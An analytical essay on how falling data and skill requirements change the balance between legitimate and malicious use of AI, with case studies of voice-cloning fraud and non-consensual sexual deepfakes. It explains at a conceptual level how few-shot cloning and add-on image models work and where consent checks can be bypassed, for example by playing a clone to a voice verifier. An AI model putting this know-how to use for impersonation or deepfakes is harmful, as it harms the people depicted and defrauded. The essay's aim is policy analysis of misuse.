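# How Lower Data, Compute and Skill Requirements Shift the Balance Between Legitimate and Malicious Use of AI

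## What an input requirement is and whom it holds back

Using any AI capability takes some combination of data, computing power, money, and the skill to make the system work. A capability's input requirement is the minimum combination a person needs to get it working well enough for a given purpose. These requirements tend to fall as methods improve, which lets more people use the capability, including some who mean harm. Researchers in AI governance study when such a fall helps people who do harm more than it helps everyone else.

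One example is voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech. An actor who wants to clone their own voice for audiobooks can record for hours, but a fraudster who wants to phone a mother in her daughter's voice may have only a voicemail greeting. ElevenLabs, which sells voice software, recommends 30 to 180 minutes of good audio for its "professional" clones and one to two minutes for its "instant" ones, with a minimum of ten seconds. Software that needed the longer recording would serve the actor but be nearly useless to the fraudster, while software that needs ten seconds can serve both. ElevenLabs says it requires explicit consent and voice verification before cloning. Even so, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that a scammer needs only a voice-cloning program and a short clip, possibly taken from something the victim's relative posted online. Arshad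 (2026) reported one such fraud in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

Data here means the examples a system learns from or copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. Skill is what the user must know or be able to do. Users can often avoid a large requirement because somebody else has already met it. A developer trains a general model on a great deal of data, and later users adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Few-shot methods need even fewer examples, such as a few seconds of speech or a few photographs.

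An input requirement depends on the purpose as much as on the software. Someone who listens to an audiobook for ten hours will notice flaws in a synthetic voice that a frightened parent misses in a two-minute call. A fraudster may therefore have a lower requirement than an audiobook actor who uses the same program.

### Legitimate users, attackers and defenders

A legitimate user uses a capability lawfully and with the consent of the people it affects. An attacker uses it to harm, deceive or rob others. A defender works to prevent, detect or repair the harm attackers cause.

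Legitimate users should be counted separately from defenders. An actor who can now produce audiobooks more cheaply, for example, has not made anyone safer from fraud. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) separate security benefits from other benefits. Their framework, which deals with the publication of research that people could misuse, weighs how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps those who protect against them. It leaves out economic growth, quality of life and the advance of science. They accept that research may do more harm than good to security and still be worth publishing for its other benefits. For the same reason, a technology's general usefulness does not show that it is safe.

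Defenders also do not need to use AI themselves. For example, the voice expert in Arshad's article recommends that families agree on a safe word.

### Performance as a function of data

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) present a simple mathematical model of falling data requirements. They mainly wanted to know whether better data efficiency, meaning more performance from the same data, would let small firms catch up with data-rich ones. The model applies equally well to other actors, including fraudsters.

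Let *d* be a quantity of data and *f(d)* the performance a system reaches with it. Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always improves performance, so that *f(d′)* > *f(d)* whenever *d′* > *d*, and that returns diminish beyond some point. For example, an extra hour of recording improves performance less when the existing recording is long than when it is short. Better data efficiency replaces the old curve with a higher one, for which they offer three forms.

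- *f(d + c)*, with *c* > 0. Everyone receives the equivalent of a fixed extra amount of data. This suits transfer learning, in which a system trained on one body of data reuses what it has learned on another task.
- *f(a·d)*, with *a* > 1. Each piece of data counts for more, for instance because better sensors collected it or because the algorithm asks for the most informative examples.
- *f(g(d))*, with *g(d)* > *d*. This is the general case.

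Since *g(d)* is larger than *d*, and more data always helps, *f(g(d))* is larger than *f(d)*. People with the same data as before therefore get better results, which is the performance effect. If *g* is continuous, there is also some smaller amount *d′* for which *g(d′)* is at least *d*, so a person with only *d′* now does as well as someone with *d* did before, which is the access effect. On a graph of results against data, both effects describe the same shift of the curve, which can be read as a move up (performance) or a move left (access). As long as everyone can use the same algorithms, a developer who improves results for existing users also enables people who previously had too little data.

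An example with invented numbers shows how uneven the gains can be. Let *d* be minutes of clean speech, and let *f(d)* = 100·*d*/(*d* + 10) be the quality of a cloned voice on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a score of 50 is enough to deceive a relative over a poor telephone line.

| Speech available | Old system, *f(d)* | Each minute counts tenfold, *f(10·d)* | Nine free minutes for everyone, *f(d + 9)* |
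|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (a voicemail) | 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 91 | 66 |
| 90 minutes (the actor) | 90 | 99 | 91 |

Under either improvement, the amount of speech needed to deceive a relative falls from ten minutes to one. The fraudster with a voicemail, who failed before, now succeeds. The actor, who already had a good clone, gets a better one in the tenfold case and hardly notices the change in the other. The number of possible victims also grows, because fraudsters who could already imitate a podcast host with hours of speech online can now imitate almost anyone who has recorded a greeting.

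The additive form fails when there is little or no recording of the target. With no recording, *f(0 + 9)* is 47, which wrongly implies that software could nearly reproduce a voice it had never received. Training on other people's speech can replace most of a recording of the target, but the software still needs some sample of that person's voice.

Tucker and colleagues also infer that the multiplicative form makes each further piece of data more valuable. In the example, this is true only for people who have little data. A second minute of speech used to add 8 points to the fraudster's clone and now adds 17, so the fraudster has more reason to look for another clip. The actor's ninety-first minute used to add about a tenth of a point and now adds about a hundredth.

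Tucker and colleagues stress that performance is also different from usefulness. Some products, such as self-driving cars, have little value until their performance passes a threshold. Near the top of a scale, small gains can be worth a lot. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes an average of 99 tasks before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. That difference would matter greatly to a bank that screens every incoming call for fake voices, but not to a fraudster who can hang up and try another number.

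The model covers only data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) extends both effects to compute. Skill is harder to quantify because it has no obvious unit.

### Uplift

Evaluators use the word "uplift" for how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the best tools they would otherwise have. The word often comes up in discussions of weapons, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that it also covers beneficial gains. A bank's fraud team, for example, can receive uplift.

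*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring harmful uplift as a ratio, *U* = HAI/H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI system and H is their performance with only conventional tools such as web search. If the old cloning software is the conventional tool in the example above, the tenfold improvement gives the fraudster a ratio of 5.5 and the actor a ratio of 1.1. These ratios match intuition, but they don't show whether someone has crossed the threshold for success. A fraudster who went from 1 point to 6 would have a ratio of 6 but still deceive nobody, while one who went from 49 to 51 would have a ratio barely above 1 but become able to carry out the fraud.

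Vaccaro and colleagues treat separately the case where people could not do the task at all without help. H is then zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they read as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This makes sense for tasks that a person either completes or does not, but on a graded scale the ratio would also be infinite for someone whose score rose from zero to just above zero. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion of uplift itself "not well defined", which makes it difficult to measure.

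### From wider access to more harm

Tucker and colleagues first apply the access effect to misuse, arguing that the more people can use a capability, the more likely it is that one of them is malicious. Their example is deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio of real people. A method that needed thousands of hours of video of its subject would do little damage, but a system from 2019 could work from as few as 32 frames. They conclude that data efficiency is "a crucial parameter in judging misuse potential".

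They do not conclude that misuse must rise with it, because defenders gain access to better tools too. In their account, the net effect depends on the offense-defense balance in the domain, how widely people adopt defences, and whether attackers' or defenders' capabilities improve faster as efficiency grows. Their example is software that finds security flaws, which an attacker can use to break in and a developer can use to repair a program before release. The passage offers no data on any of the three conditions, so it is better read as a list of questions to investigate than as a forecast.

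The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, trace the idea to the study of war, where scholars commonly express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. They add that the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors, and that it can change as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment first favours attackers, who exploit gaps in the defence, and later favours defenders, who eventually close those gaps. A fall in an input requirement acts rather like extra investment by both sides, so if their models are right, it could help attackers where defences are weak and defenders where they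 are strong.

Even when the balance favours defence, it protects only those who adopt defences. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), results that favour cyberdefence rest on the assumption that companies will invest in it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the UK's National Cyber Security Centre's view that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries. Organisations with little money and old computer systems may be unable to keep up.

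Even specialists in a single field disagree about which side improves faster. Some analysts argue that AI currently favours cyberattackers, who can fail many times and need only one method that works. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found near-parity when AI agents attacked and defended in live contests, once the scoring required defenders to keep their services running. However, both sides in those contests faced the same constraints, which is rarely true outside a contest.

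### The binding constraint

A binding constraint is the one shortage that stops a person from succeeding, so relieving any other shortage changes nothing. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) built a method for development policy on this idea in *Growth Diagnostics*. The size of a barrier is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. For example, they note that a country may tax international borrowing very heavily, yet removing the tax could have a minuscule effect on growth if the country has enough savings and lacks demand for investment.

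The same drop in a data requirement can be decisive for an attacker, a convenience for a legitimate user and no help to a defender, as voice cloning shows. Fraudsters who wanted to imitate a victim's relative were limited mainly by data, because the relative would not record samples for them. An actor cloning their own voice always had enough data, and may be held up instead by publishers who refuse synthetic narration. Defenders may also face obstacles other than data. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that even a detector able to recognise a synthetic voice might require surveillance of calls and a lot of computation, and might flag ordinary conversations by mistake. Reducing the audio needed for a clone solves none of these problems.

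Input requirements also hold back some attackers more than others. An intelligence service that can tap a telephone for weeks was never short of recordings. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, in which the people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. Program code matters most to people with modest abilities, while a model's trained parameters matter most to people who could not afford the training.

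An attacker who overcomes one shortage is then held back by another. The fraudster with a convincing clone still needs the mother's number and a way to collect the money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this reasoning to hacking. They divide attacks into stages, look for the bottlenecks where attackers have needed the most time, money or expertise, and test whether an AI system reduces what those stages require. They also distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. The curve *f(d)* captures only capability uplift, since it gives the quality of one cloned voice and not the number of calls a fraudster can make in a day.

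For any given capability, the effect of a steep fall in a requirement therefore depends on which attackers lacked that input, what they still lack, and whether defenders lacked it too.

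## Voice cloning from a few seconds of speech

Around 2017, software that spoke in a particular person's voice could require about 20 hours of that person's speech. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, a reduction by a factor of about 24,000 in roughly a decade. The early reductions probably mattered most to patients who were about to lose their speech, while the latest ones mattered most to fraudsters.

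### From hours to seconds

The first large reduction in the amount of speech needed from each person came from training one model on many speakers. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) notes that a single-speaker model could need about 20 hours of recordings, while a model trained on 108 speakers together needed about 20 minutes from each, or some 36 hours in total.

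That model could only speak in the 108 voices it had learned. Arık and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu showed two ways to add a new voice afterwards from one to ten short samples. By 2026 the samples had shrunk further. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2026) describes cloning a voice from three seconds of speech. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) presents a commercial Turkish system that accepts clips of 3 to 30 seconds.

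These programs accept clips as short as three seconds, but deceiving someone may take a longer one. Saygili and colleagues tested the effect of clip length with four speakers. They used a program that turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 for a perfect match. Clones from 5 seconds of speech scored 0.56 against real recordings of the same person, and clones from 20 to 30 seconds scored between 0.64 and 0.67. They warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05. The gap here is larger than that, so the shorter clip did make the clones less similar to the real voice, but not by a great deal.

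Background noise in a recording could harm the cloned speech more than the recording's short length. When the noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech, the Turkish system skipped 29% to 49% of the words it was supposed to say. A long enough clip from a noisy party may therefore still be unusable to a fraudster.

### How a short clip became enough

Arık and colleagues started from a model with two kinds of parameters. A large set, *W*, is shared by all speakers and determines how text becomes sound. Each speaker also has a short list of numbers, the embedding *e*, which captures traits such as pitch, speaking rate and accent. The model generates speech for a text *t* in a speaker's voice by computing *f(t; W, e)*. Cloning a new voice mostly means finding the right *e* for a person whose speech wasn't in the model's training data.

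Speaker adaptation finds it by fine-tuning:

1. The user supplies a few recordings of the new speaker, with transcripts.
2. The model reads each transcript aloud, and the training program measures how far the result is from the real recording.
3. The program changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats the process many times.

The program can adjust either the embedding alone, which had 128 numbers in this experiment, or the whole model, which had about 25 million. Adjusting the whole model can match a voice more closely, but with very few samples the model may also learn incidental features of the recordings, so training has to stop early.

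In speaker encoding, training is finished before the new speaker's voice is needed. Arık and colleagues trained a second network, the encoder, on recordings of people whose embeddings the main model had already learned. The encoder predicted each person's embedding from their recordings, and training reduced the gap between the predicted and learned embeddings. The encoder can then predict an embedding for a new speaker without a transcript or further training.

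Arık and colleagues trained their system on recordings of 2,484 speakers and cloned the voices of 108 others. Online listeners then rated each clone's similarity to the real person's voice on a four-point scale.

| Method | Transcript needed | Time to clone a voice | Similarity, 1 sample | Similarity, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, embedding only | Yes | about 8 hours | 2.66 | 2.95 |
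| Adaptation, whole model | Yes | 0.5 to 5 minutes | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Encoding | No | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.48 | 2.85 |
| Encoding, with encoder and model tuned together beforehand | No | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 2.59 | 2.77 |

For comparison, two real recordings of the same person scored 3.91, and recordings of two different people scored 1.52.

The four methods performed similarly with one sample, but whole-model adaptation performed best with ten. Someone with very little audio could therefore use the encoder with almost no loss in performance, and without needing a transcript or waiting for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was more useful to someone with more audio. Alania-2 still offers both options. Its "instant" clones use a short clip directly, while its "professional" clones take about two minutes to fine-tune on one to five minutes of speech. In a test with four speakers, fine-tuning raised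 the similarity score from 0.65 to 0.77.

Researchers often call the methods without fine-tuning "zero-shot", which can mislead because they still need a short clip of the new speaker. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) defines a zero-shot system as one that uses such a clip without further training for that speaker. It defines "few-shot" as fine-tuning on a few seconds to five minutes of audio, with five minutes as the limit because more is hard to obtain in practice.

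Szklanny and Lachowicz (2022), in *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System*, used an older method, without this pretraining, to build a synthetic voice for a Polish patient with cancer of the larynx. Their system had to learn Polish pronunciation from the patient's own recordings. They chose 2,150 sentences for the patient to read, aiming to include every speech sound at least 40 times and every pair of neighbouring sounds at least four times. A model pretrained on thousands of speakers has already learned how one sound runs into the next. It needs the new speaker's recordings only to learn what is particular to that speaker, which takes far fewer numbers to describe.

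This works only if the model was trained on varied enough speakers. Arık and colleagues repeated their experiment with just 84 training speakers. When they adapted only the embedding, similarity was 2.42 with one sample and 2.37 with a hundred, so the extra recordings did not help. Apparently no embedding could make the model produce the new voice, however many recordings it was given. When they adapted the whole model, similarity still rose from 2.55 to 3.14. The size of the bonus *c* in Tucker and colleagues' additive form therefore depends on which speakers' voices the developer collected.

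Developers have since collected far more speech for training voice-cloning models. The 2018 experiment used 820 hours of speech, while Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than 5 million hours. *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a collection with 1.13 million English speakers. The total data behind a cloned voice has therefore grown enormously, while the amount needed from the target has fallen to almost nothing.

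Newer systems can also work without a separate encoder. VALL-E, an influential example described by Azzuni and El Saddik, converts sound into a sequence of discrete units and treats speech as a language model treats text. Given a clip as a prompt, it produces further units in the same voice. Qwen3-TTS supports both methods. The user can supply a clip alone, from which an encoder derives an embedding, or a clip with its transcript as a prompt, which preserves rhythm and intonation better. Its smaller version starts producing sound in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for live conversation. MimicLM converts one person's speech into another's and copies accent and emotion as well as tone. These improvements make dubbing and voice assistants better, but they would also make a fraudulent call more convincing, which is a performance effect.

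### Patients and performers

For an actor who can record in a studio all week, cloning a voice from a few seconds of speech only saves some time. The actor may still prefer to record for longer, because clones fine-tuned on more speech sound closer to the original.

Patients who are about to lose their speech can record themselves first, a practice known as voice banking, but they may have little time and little strength. Szklanny and Lachowicz learned of their patient a few days before surgeons were due to remove the larynx. The patient was too ill for a studio, so they set up an acoustic booth at the patient's home and recorded all 2,150 sentences in two sessions of two hours each. They finished a few hours before the patient went to hospital. Among the commercial services at the time, according to Szklanny and Lachowicz, ModelTalker asked for 400 to 1,800 speech samples and CereProc for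 about four hours of speech. Few of the companies they surveyed offered the service in Polish.

The Polish case shows that a determined team could meet the old requirement, but most patients don't have such a team. In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to fit voice banking into an ordinary clinic visit at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru. Their patients were awaiting major glossectomy, the surgical removal of half or more of the tongue. Each patient spoke into an iPhone in a sound-treated room for roughly 30 to 60 seconds about their life and illness.

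Dange and colleagues enrolled 34 patients but excluded eight whose recordings were too poor to clone. The remaining 26 spoke Kannada, Tamil, Hindi or Indian English. The team gives the average recording as 41 seconds, although the durations they list for individual patients average about 46. From each recording they took a reference clip of 10 to 12 seconds and gave it to IndicF5, an open-source model for Indian languages. The model ran offline on a workstation with no graphics processor and took about half an hour per voice.

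The team then compared the clones with the patients' real voices, using three programs like those Saygili and colleagues used. The average scores were 0.933, 0.969 and 0.806. Each program has its own scale, so Dange and colleagues also scored different parts of each patient's real recording against one another, and different patients against one another, for reference. The clones' averages were within 0.06 of the same-patient scores and well above the different-patient scores. There were exceptions, including one patient's clone that scored 0.50 on the third program. The averages may also slightly overstate the resemblance, since half of the synthetic samples repeated words from the patient's own recording.

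After surgery, the patients listened to their clones and filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale. Their answers averaged about 4.5 on whether the voice was recognisably theirs, about 3.5 on whether they would want to use or recommend it, and about 2.5 on whether they were comfortable hearing it. The questionnaire was new and had not yet been formally validated. Dange and colleagues did not test whether the clones helped patients communicate, made them easier to understand, or improved their lives. The study is good evidence that voice cloning now needs little enough input for a clinic to provide it.

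Patients who can record their voice before a planned operation probably don't need three-second cloning, since someone who can talk for one minute can usually talk for five. They gained access to voice cloning when the amount of speech required fell from hours to minutes, and a further reduction to seconds adds little unless they are very weak. That further reduction does matter for another important group of legitimate users, people who lost their speech without warning. Like fraudsters, they may have only a short recording to work from, such as a voicemail or a few words in a family video.

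### What fraud figures can show

In its figures for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began to label complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the centre counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. Investment fraud made up about 70% of the AI-labelled losses. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in an emergency, accounted for a little over $5 million, or less than 1%.

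The $5 million figure is weak evidence that voice cloning does little harm. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only when the complainant mentions AI, and a victim who believed the voice may never learn that software produced it. Victims may also blame AI when a person imitated the voice over a bad line. The FBI expects undercounting to be the larger error, at least for investment fraud, where it says many victims don't realise that AI may be involved. Other categories could also include losses from cloned voices. Companies reported about $30 million in AI-labelled losses to fraudulent payment requests, but that total covers AI-written emails as well as calls in an executive's voice.

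Figures from the FTC (2026) are larger and even less specific. Losses from imposter scams rose nearly 20% in 2025 to $3.5 billion, with more than a million reports, but the category covers anyone who pretends to be someone else. Reports of scammers posing as government officials rose 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the FTC had no specific data on voice cloning. Under-reporting affects all of these totals. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official described reported losses as a fraction of the real ones.

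Even a perfect count of calls with cloned voices would not measure how much cloning added to fraud. Fraudsters phoned grandparents pretending to be a distressed grandchild long before they had cloning software, and some of today's calls would have succeeded without it. There are also no earlier figures for comparison, because the AI label was first used in 2025. One useful sign of an access effect would be a change in whose voices fraudsters imitate. If a shortage of recordings held them back, imitations should spread from people with hours of speech online to people with almost none. Neither agency's published totals record whose voices were imitated.

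Collections of individual cases give a better idea of the kinds of harm. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, gathered 569 incidents from public databases and 1,067 reports from people in the United States, including voice actors, internet personalities and political staff. They cite criminals who used executives' synthetic voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million, and a school athletic director who fabricated racist remarks in the principal's voice. The second case involves no theft, so a fraud total would not include it. Because they sought out people from particular groups, their collection cannot show how common each harm is. They argue that voice actors and minor internet personalities may be especially exposed, since they have plenty of speech online but fewer legal resources than a film star.

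### What listeners notice

A clone that scores well with a computer program may still fail to convince a human listener. In Arık and colleagues' 2018 study, more than 70% of listeners' judgments were that a clone made from ten samples and a real recording came from the same speaker. But listeners found the ten-sample clones much less natural, giving them average ratings between 2.7 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.66 for real recordings.

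Systems have improved a great deal since then, and Sharma and colleagues cite recent studies in which listeners struggled to tell real from synthetic speech. An executive at Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection, goes further in Axios's article and claims that people can no longer hear any difference. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in making that claim.

Fraud depends mostly on whether a listener believes that speech comes from a particular person, rather than on whether they can tell that it is synthetic. One item in the Bengaluru questionnaire was whether the rater would believe the voice was the patient's if they heard it on a phone call. Relatives and patients both gave the group of items that includes this one an average rating of about 4.5 out of 5. That result is encouraging for patients, and would be equally encouraging for a fraudster. However, the relatives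 knew that they were listening to a clone, so they were judging how convincing it was and were not at risk of being deceived.

A test that better matched the fraud would play real and cloned voices over the phone to people who know the speaker well and have no reason to be suspicious. They might be harder to deceive than the strangers in an online listening test because they know the voice, though fear and a poor line might make them easier to deceive. Including a realistic emergency in such a test would be difficult to do ethically, which is one reason to be cautious about any single figure for how often people are fooled.

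### Consent checks

When voice cloning required hours of clean speech, few people could get enough recordings of someone else without that person's cooperation. The requirement therefore limited cloning without consent, although it wasn't designed to. Services now try to restore that limit by asking for proof that the speaker agrees.

Many voice cloning companies have made little effort to prevent misuse. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, covered products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of the six lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios, researchers could easily clone a voice on those four from publicly accessible audio, and the services had no technical mechanism to confirm that the speaker had consented. Four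 of the six services made custom clones for free. Consumer Reports asked companies to add a way to confirm consent and argued that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law. The companies may have changed their products since.

Alania-2 has one of the more thorough checks, though only for its professional clones. The speaker has 15 minutes to read a random sentence aloud in the browser, drawn from about three million combinations. The system then checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the recordings the user uploaded. Saygili and colleagues tested the voice match on 13 consenting speakers. It rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of attempts by the wrong person.

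These error rates are good against impostors who use their own voices, as those in the test did, but a fraudster might play a clone instead. The company's service refuses to synthesise any sentence currently in use as a challenge, but a fraudster could still use another company's software. The voice match requires a similarity of 0.45, while the system's instant clones score around 0.65 against real recordings of the same person. If both figures are on the same scale, a good clone made with other software would probably pass.

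For instant clones, the user only has to state that the speaker has consented, and the company keeps a record of the statement. Saygili and colleagues call this a gap and plan to add live verification. They say they protected professional clones first because those reproduce a voice more closely, which makes sense if the aim is to protect the best copies. But this means the stricter check currently applies to the product that legitimate users have most reason to choose. A fraudster with a ten-second clip doesn't have enough audio for a professional clone, and may not need one for a two-minute call.

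Extending the live reading to every clone would be an improvement. It would protect podcast hosts and politicians better than the old data requirement did, because hours of their speech were already public. It would also shut out people who have already lost their speech, so services would need another way to confirm their identity, perhaps through a hospital.

In another respect, consent checks are much weaker than the need for 20 hours of speech, which applied to everyone, whatever software they used. A consent check applies only where a company has chosen to install it, so if five services out of six verify consent properly, a fraudster can use the sixth. The protection across the whole market is therefore closer to that of the least careful service than to the average.

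### Models that anyone can download

A fraudster with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, does not need a voice-cloning service, so the most careless service matters less. The Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify it freely. A developer could build a consent check into such a program, but a user with modest programming skill could remove it, and the developer has no practical way to recall copies already downloaded. Saygili and colleagues kept the weights of Alania-2 private, so their checks on that model remain in place.

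The same openness made the Bengaluru study easier. Dange and colleagues could keep every recording inside the hospital, which matters for medical data. They could also use a model built for Indian languages, after finding that a standard English model did not preserve Indian accents well enough. A rule that allowed cloning only through large commercial services might have hindered these patients more than it hindered a fraudster who had already downloaded a model.

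Once people can install capable models themselves, consent checks cannot restore the protection that came from needing a long recording. The checks can still stop people who would use a simple website but would not install a model, and they can leave a record for investigators. The benefit depends on how many fraudsters fall into that group, and the FBI and FTC totals do not separate cases by the software used. The benefit is also likely to shrink as installation gets easier.

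Defences that work after the clone exists do not have this weakness. According to Axios, Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a Senate panel that he took a tearful call from someone who sounded like his son and claimed to be in jail after a car accident. A second man, posing as the son's lawyer, told him to wire money. Before Schildhorn did, his real son rang him. The outcome did not depend on which program the callers had used, if they used one at all, or on how many seconds of speech it had needed.

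## Sexual deepfakes from a few photographs

Using AI to depict a real person once took a large collection of pictures and now takes one, much as the speech needed to clone a voice fell from hours to seconds. This helped the makers of sexual deepfakes a great deal. Sexual deepfakes are synthetic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. A father can expose a clone of his son's voice by ringing his son, but showing that a sexual deepfake is fake does much less to help the person depicted.

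### From a video collection to a single picture

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that in December 2017 Reddit users made dozens of nude images of famous women with a face-swapping program. Early programs of this kind took considerable skill and gave uneven results. Systems that generated realistic video of a person's whole head required several minutes of footage or a large set of photographs of that person, as well as hours of training.

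*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) reduced the footage needed to between one and 32 frames. The researchers had video calls, games and special effects in mind. Their method resembles Baidu's voice cloning, which they cite as closely related. After training on videos of many people, one network summarises a new person's appearance as a list of 512 numbers, and another draws that person's head in any given position. The researchers then fine-tune the system briefly on the available frames. When they started from random numbers instead of the computed list, fine-tuning produced no plausible images.

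The researchers showed viewers three pictures of one person, two of them real, and asked which was fake. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Viewers found the fake in 46% of trials when the system had worked from one frame, 39% with eight and 33% with 32. With 32 frames, the number Tucker and colleagues quote, viewers therefore did no better than chance. Even with one frame, they were wrong more than half the time. However, the test used small still images, and the fakes looked less like the person when the system copied someone else's movements.

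That system only animated heads. Text-to-image models draw whatever scene a user describes, but they cannot reliably draw a private person who did not appear in their training data. A user can solve this by training a small add-on file on pictures of that person, while the general model's parameters stay fixed. The general model has already learned how faces, bodies, clothes and light look, so the add-on only has to store what distinguishes that person. Anyone with the same general model can then load the file and place the person in scenes that none of the photographs showed. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that some popular add-ons used about 200 pictures, but that many used as few as 20. Training could take about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

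"Nudifying" apps need one photograph and no training by the user. They keep the face and replace the rest, or turn the photograph into a short video. The body comes from the pictures of other people used to train the app. Ding and colleagues mention an undressing app from 2019 that could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Skill requirements fell along with the number of pictures needed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of 20 commercial sites that required little more than an upload and a click, and it puts the lowest prices at six cents an image.

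### Counting downloadable models

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how many models of real people anyone could download. They began with Civitai, a site where people share image models, because uploaders there label their work. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity", after checking that the tag almost always meant a realistic depiction of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were small add-ons. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

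To find out whom such models depict, the researchers labelled another set by hand. It contained 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, hosted on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, and excluded those that few people had downloaded. Based on their names and descriptions, 2,083 depicted a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent.

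These figures do not show how many sexual images people made. One downloaded copy of a model can be used to make any number of images, or none. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", and very few had more explicit tags, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. The count also omits models that people trained and kept to themselves, which probably include most models of private individuals.

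Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to easier customisation. That seems plausible, but Flux also produced better pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from easier access and how much from better performance.

### From celebrities to classmates

If a shortage of pictures once protected people who were not famous, their share of those depicted should grow. Cui and colleagues looked for this on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for sexual deepfakes. Over 41 days in early 2026 they identified 24,105 images and videos, of which 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put the share at 4.7%. Cui and colleagues attribute the change partly to the fall in the number of pictures needed, from about 20 to one.

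The comparison with earlier studies is weak evidence for that explanation because those studies looked at other platforms, including a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a board built around requests also reveals more of what users want. The program that separated celebrities from other people correctly classified 88 of 100 test images.

Comparisons within the 2026 data are more informative. Making a video usually takes a single picture, and 60% of the videos showed non-celebrities, compared with 53% of the still images. The general model with the most shared add-ons accounted for 36% of the fully synthetic images showing celebrities and 18% of those showing other people. Both differences are consistent with people using methods that need 20 pictures mostly on celebrities and methods that need one picture on everyone else.

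Even so, a lack of photographs may not have been what held many attackers back. A classmate or former partner often has 20 photographs of the victim, or can find them on social media. In the past, this person usually lacked the skill to make a deepfake. People who post requests on the board still lack it, so they supply a photograph and a more experienced user does the work. One of these experienced users produced 780 items. For attackers who know their victims, easy apps may have mattered more than the drop in the number of photographs needed. That drop matters most when the attacker has only one photograph. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that abusers made sexual images of a Tennessee teenager from high school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

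### Images and victims

In late December 2025 the social network X began letting users edit any picture posted there with one click, using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. An attacker did not have to save the victim's photograph first. Users soon made large numbers of requests for Grok to undress people.

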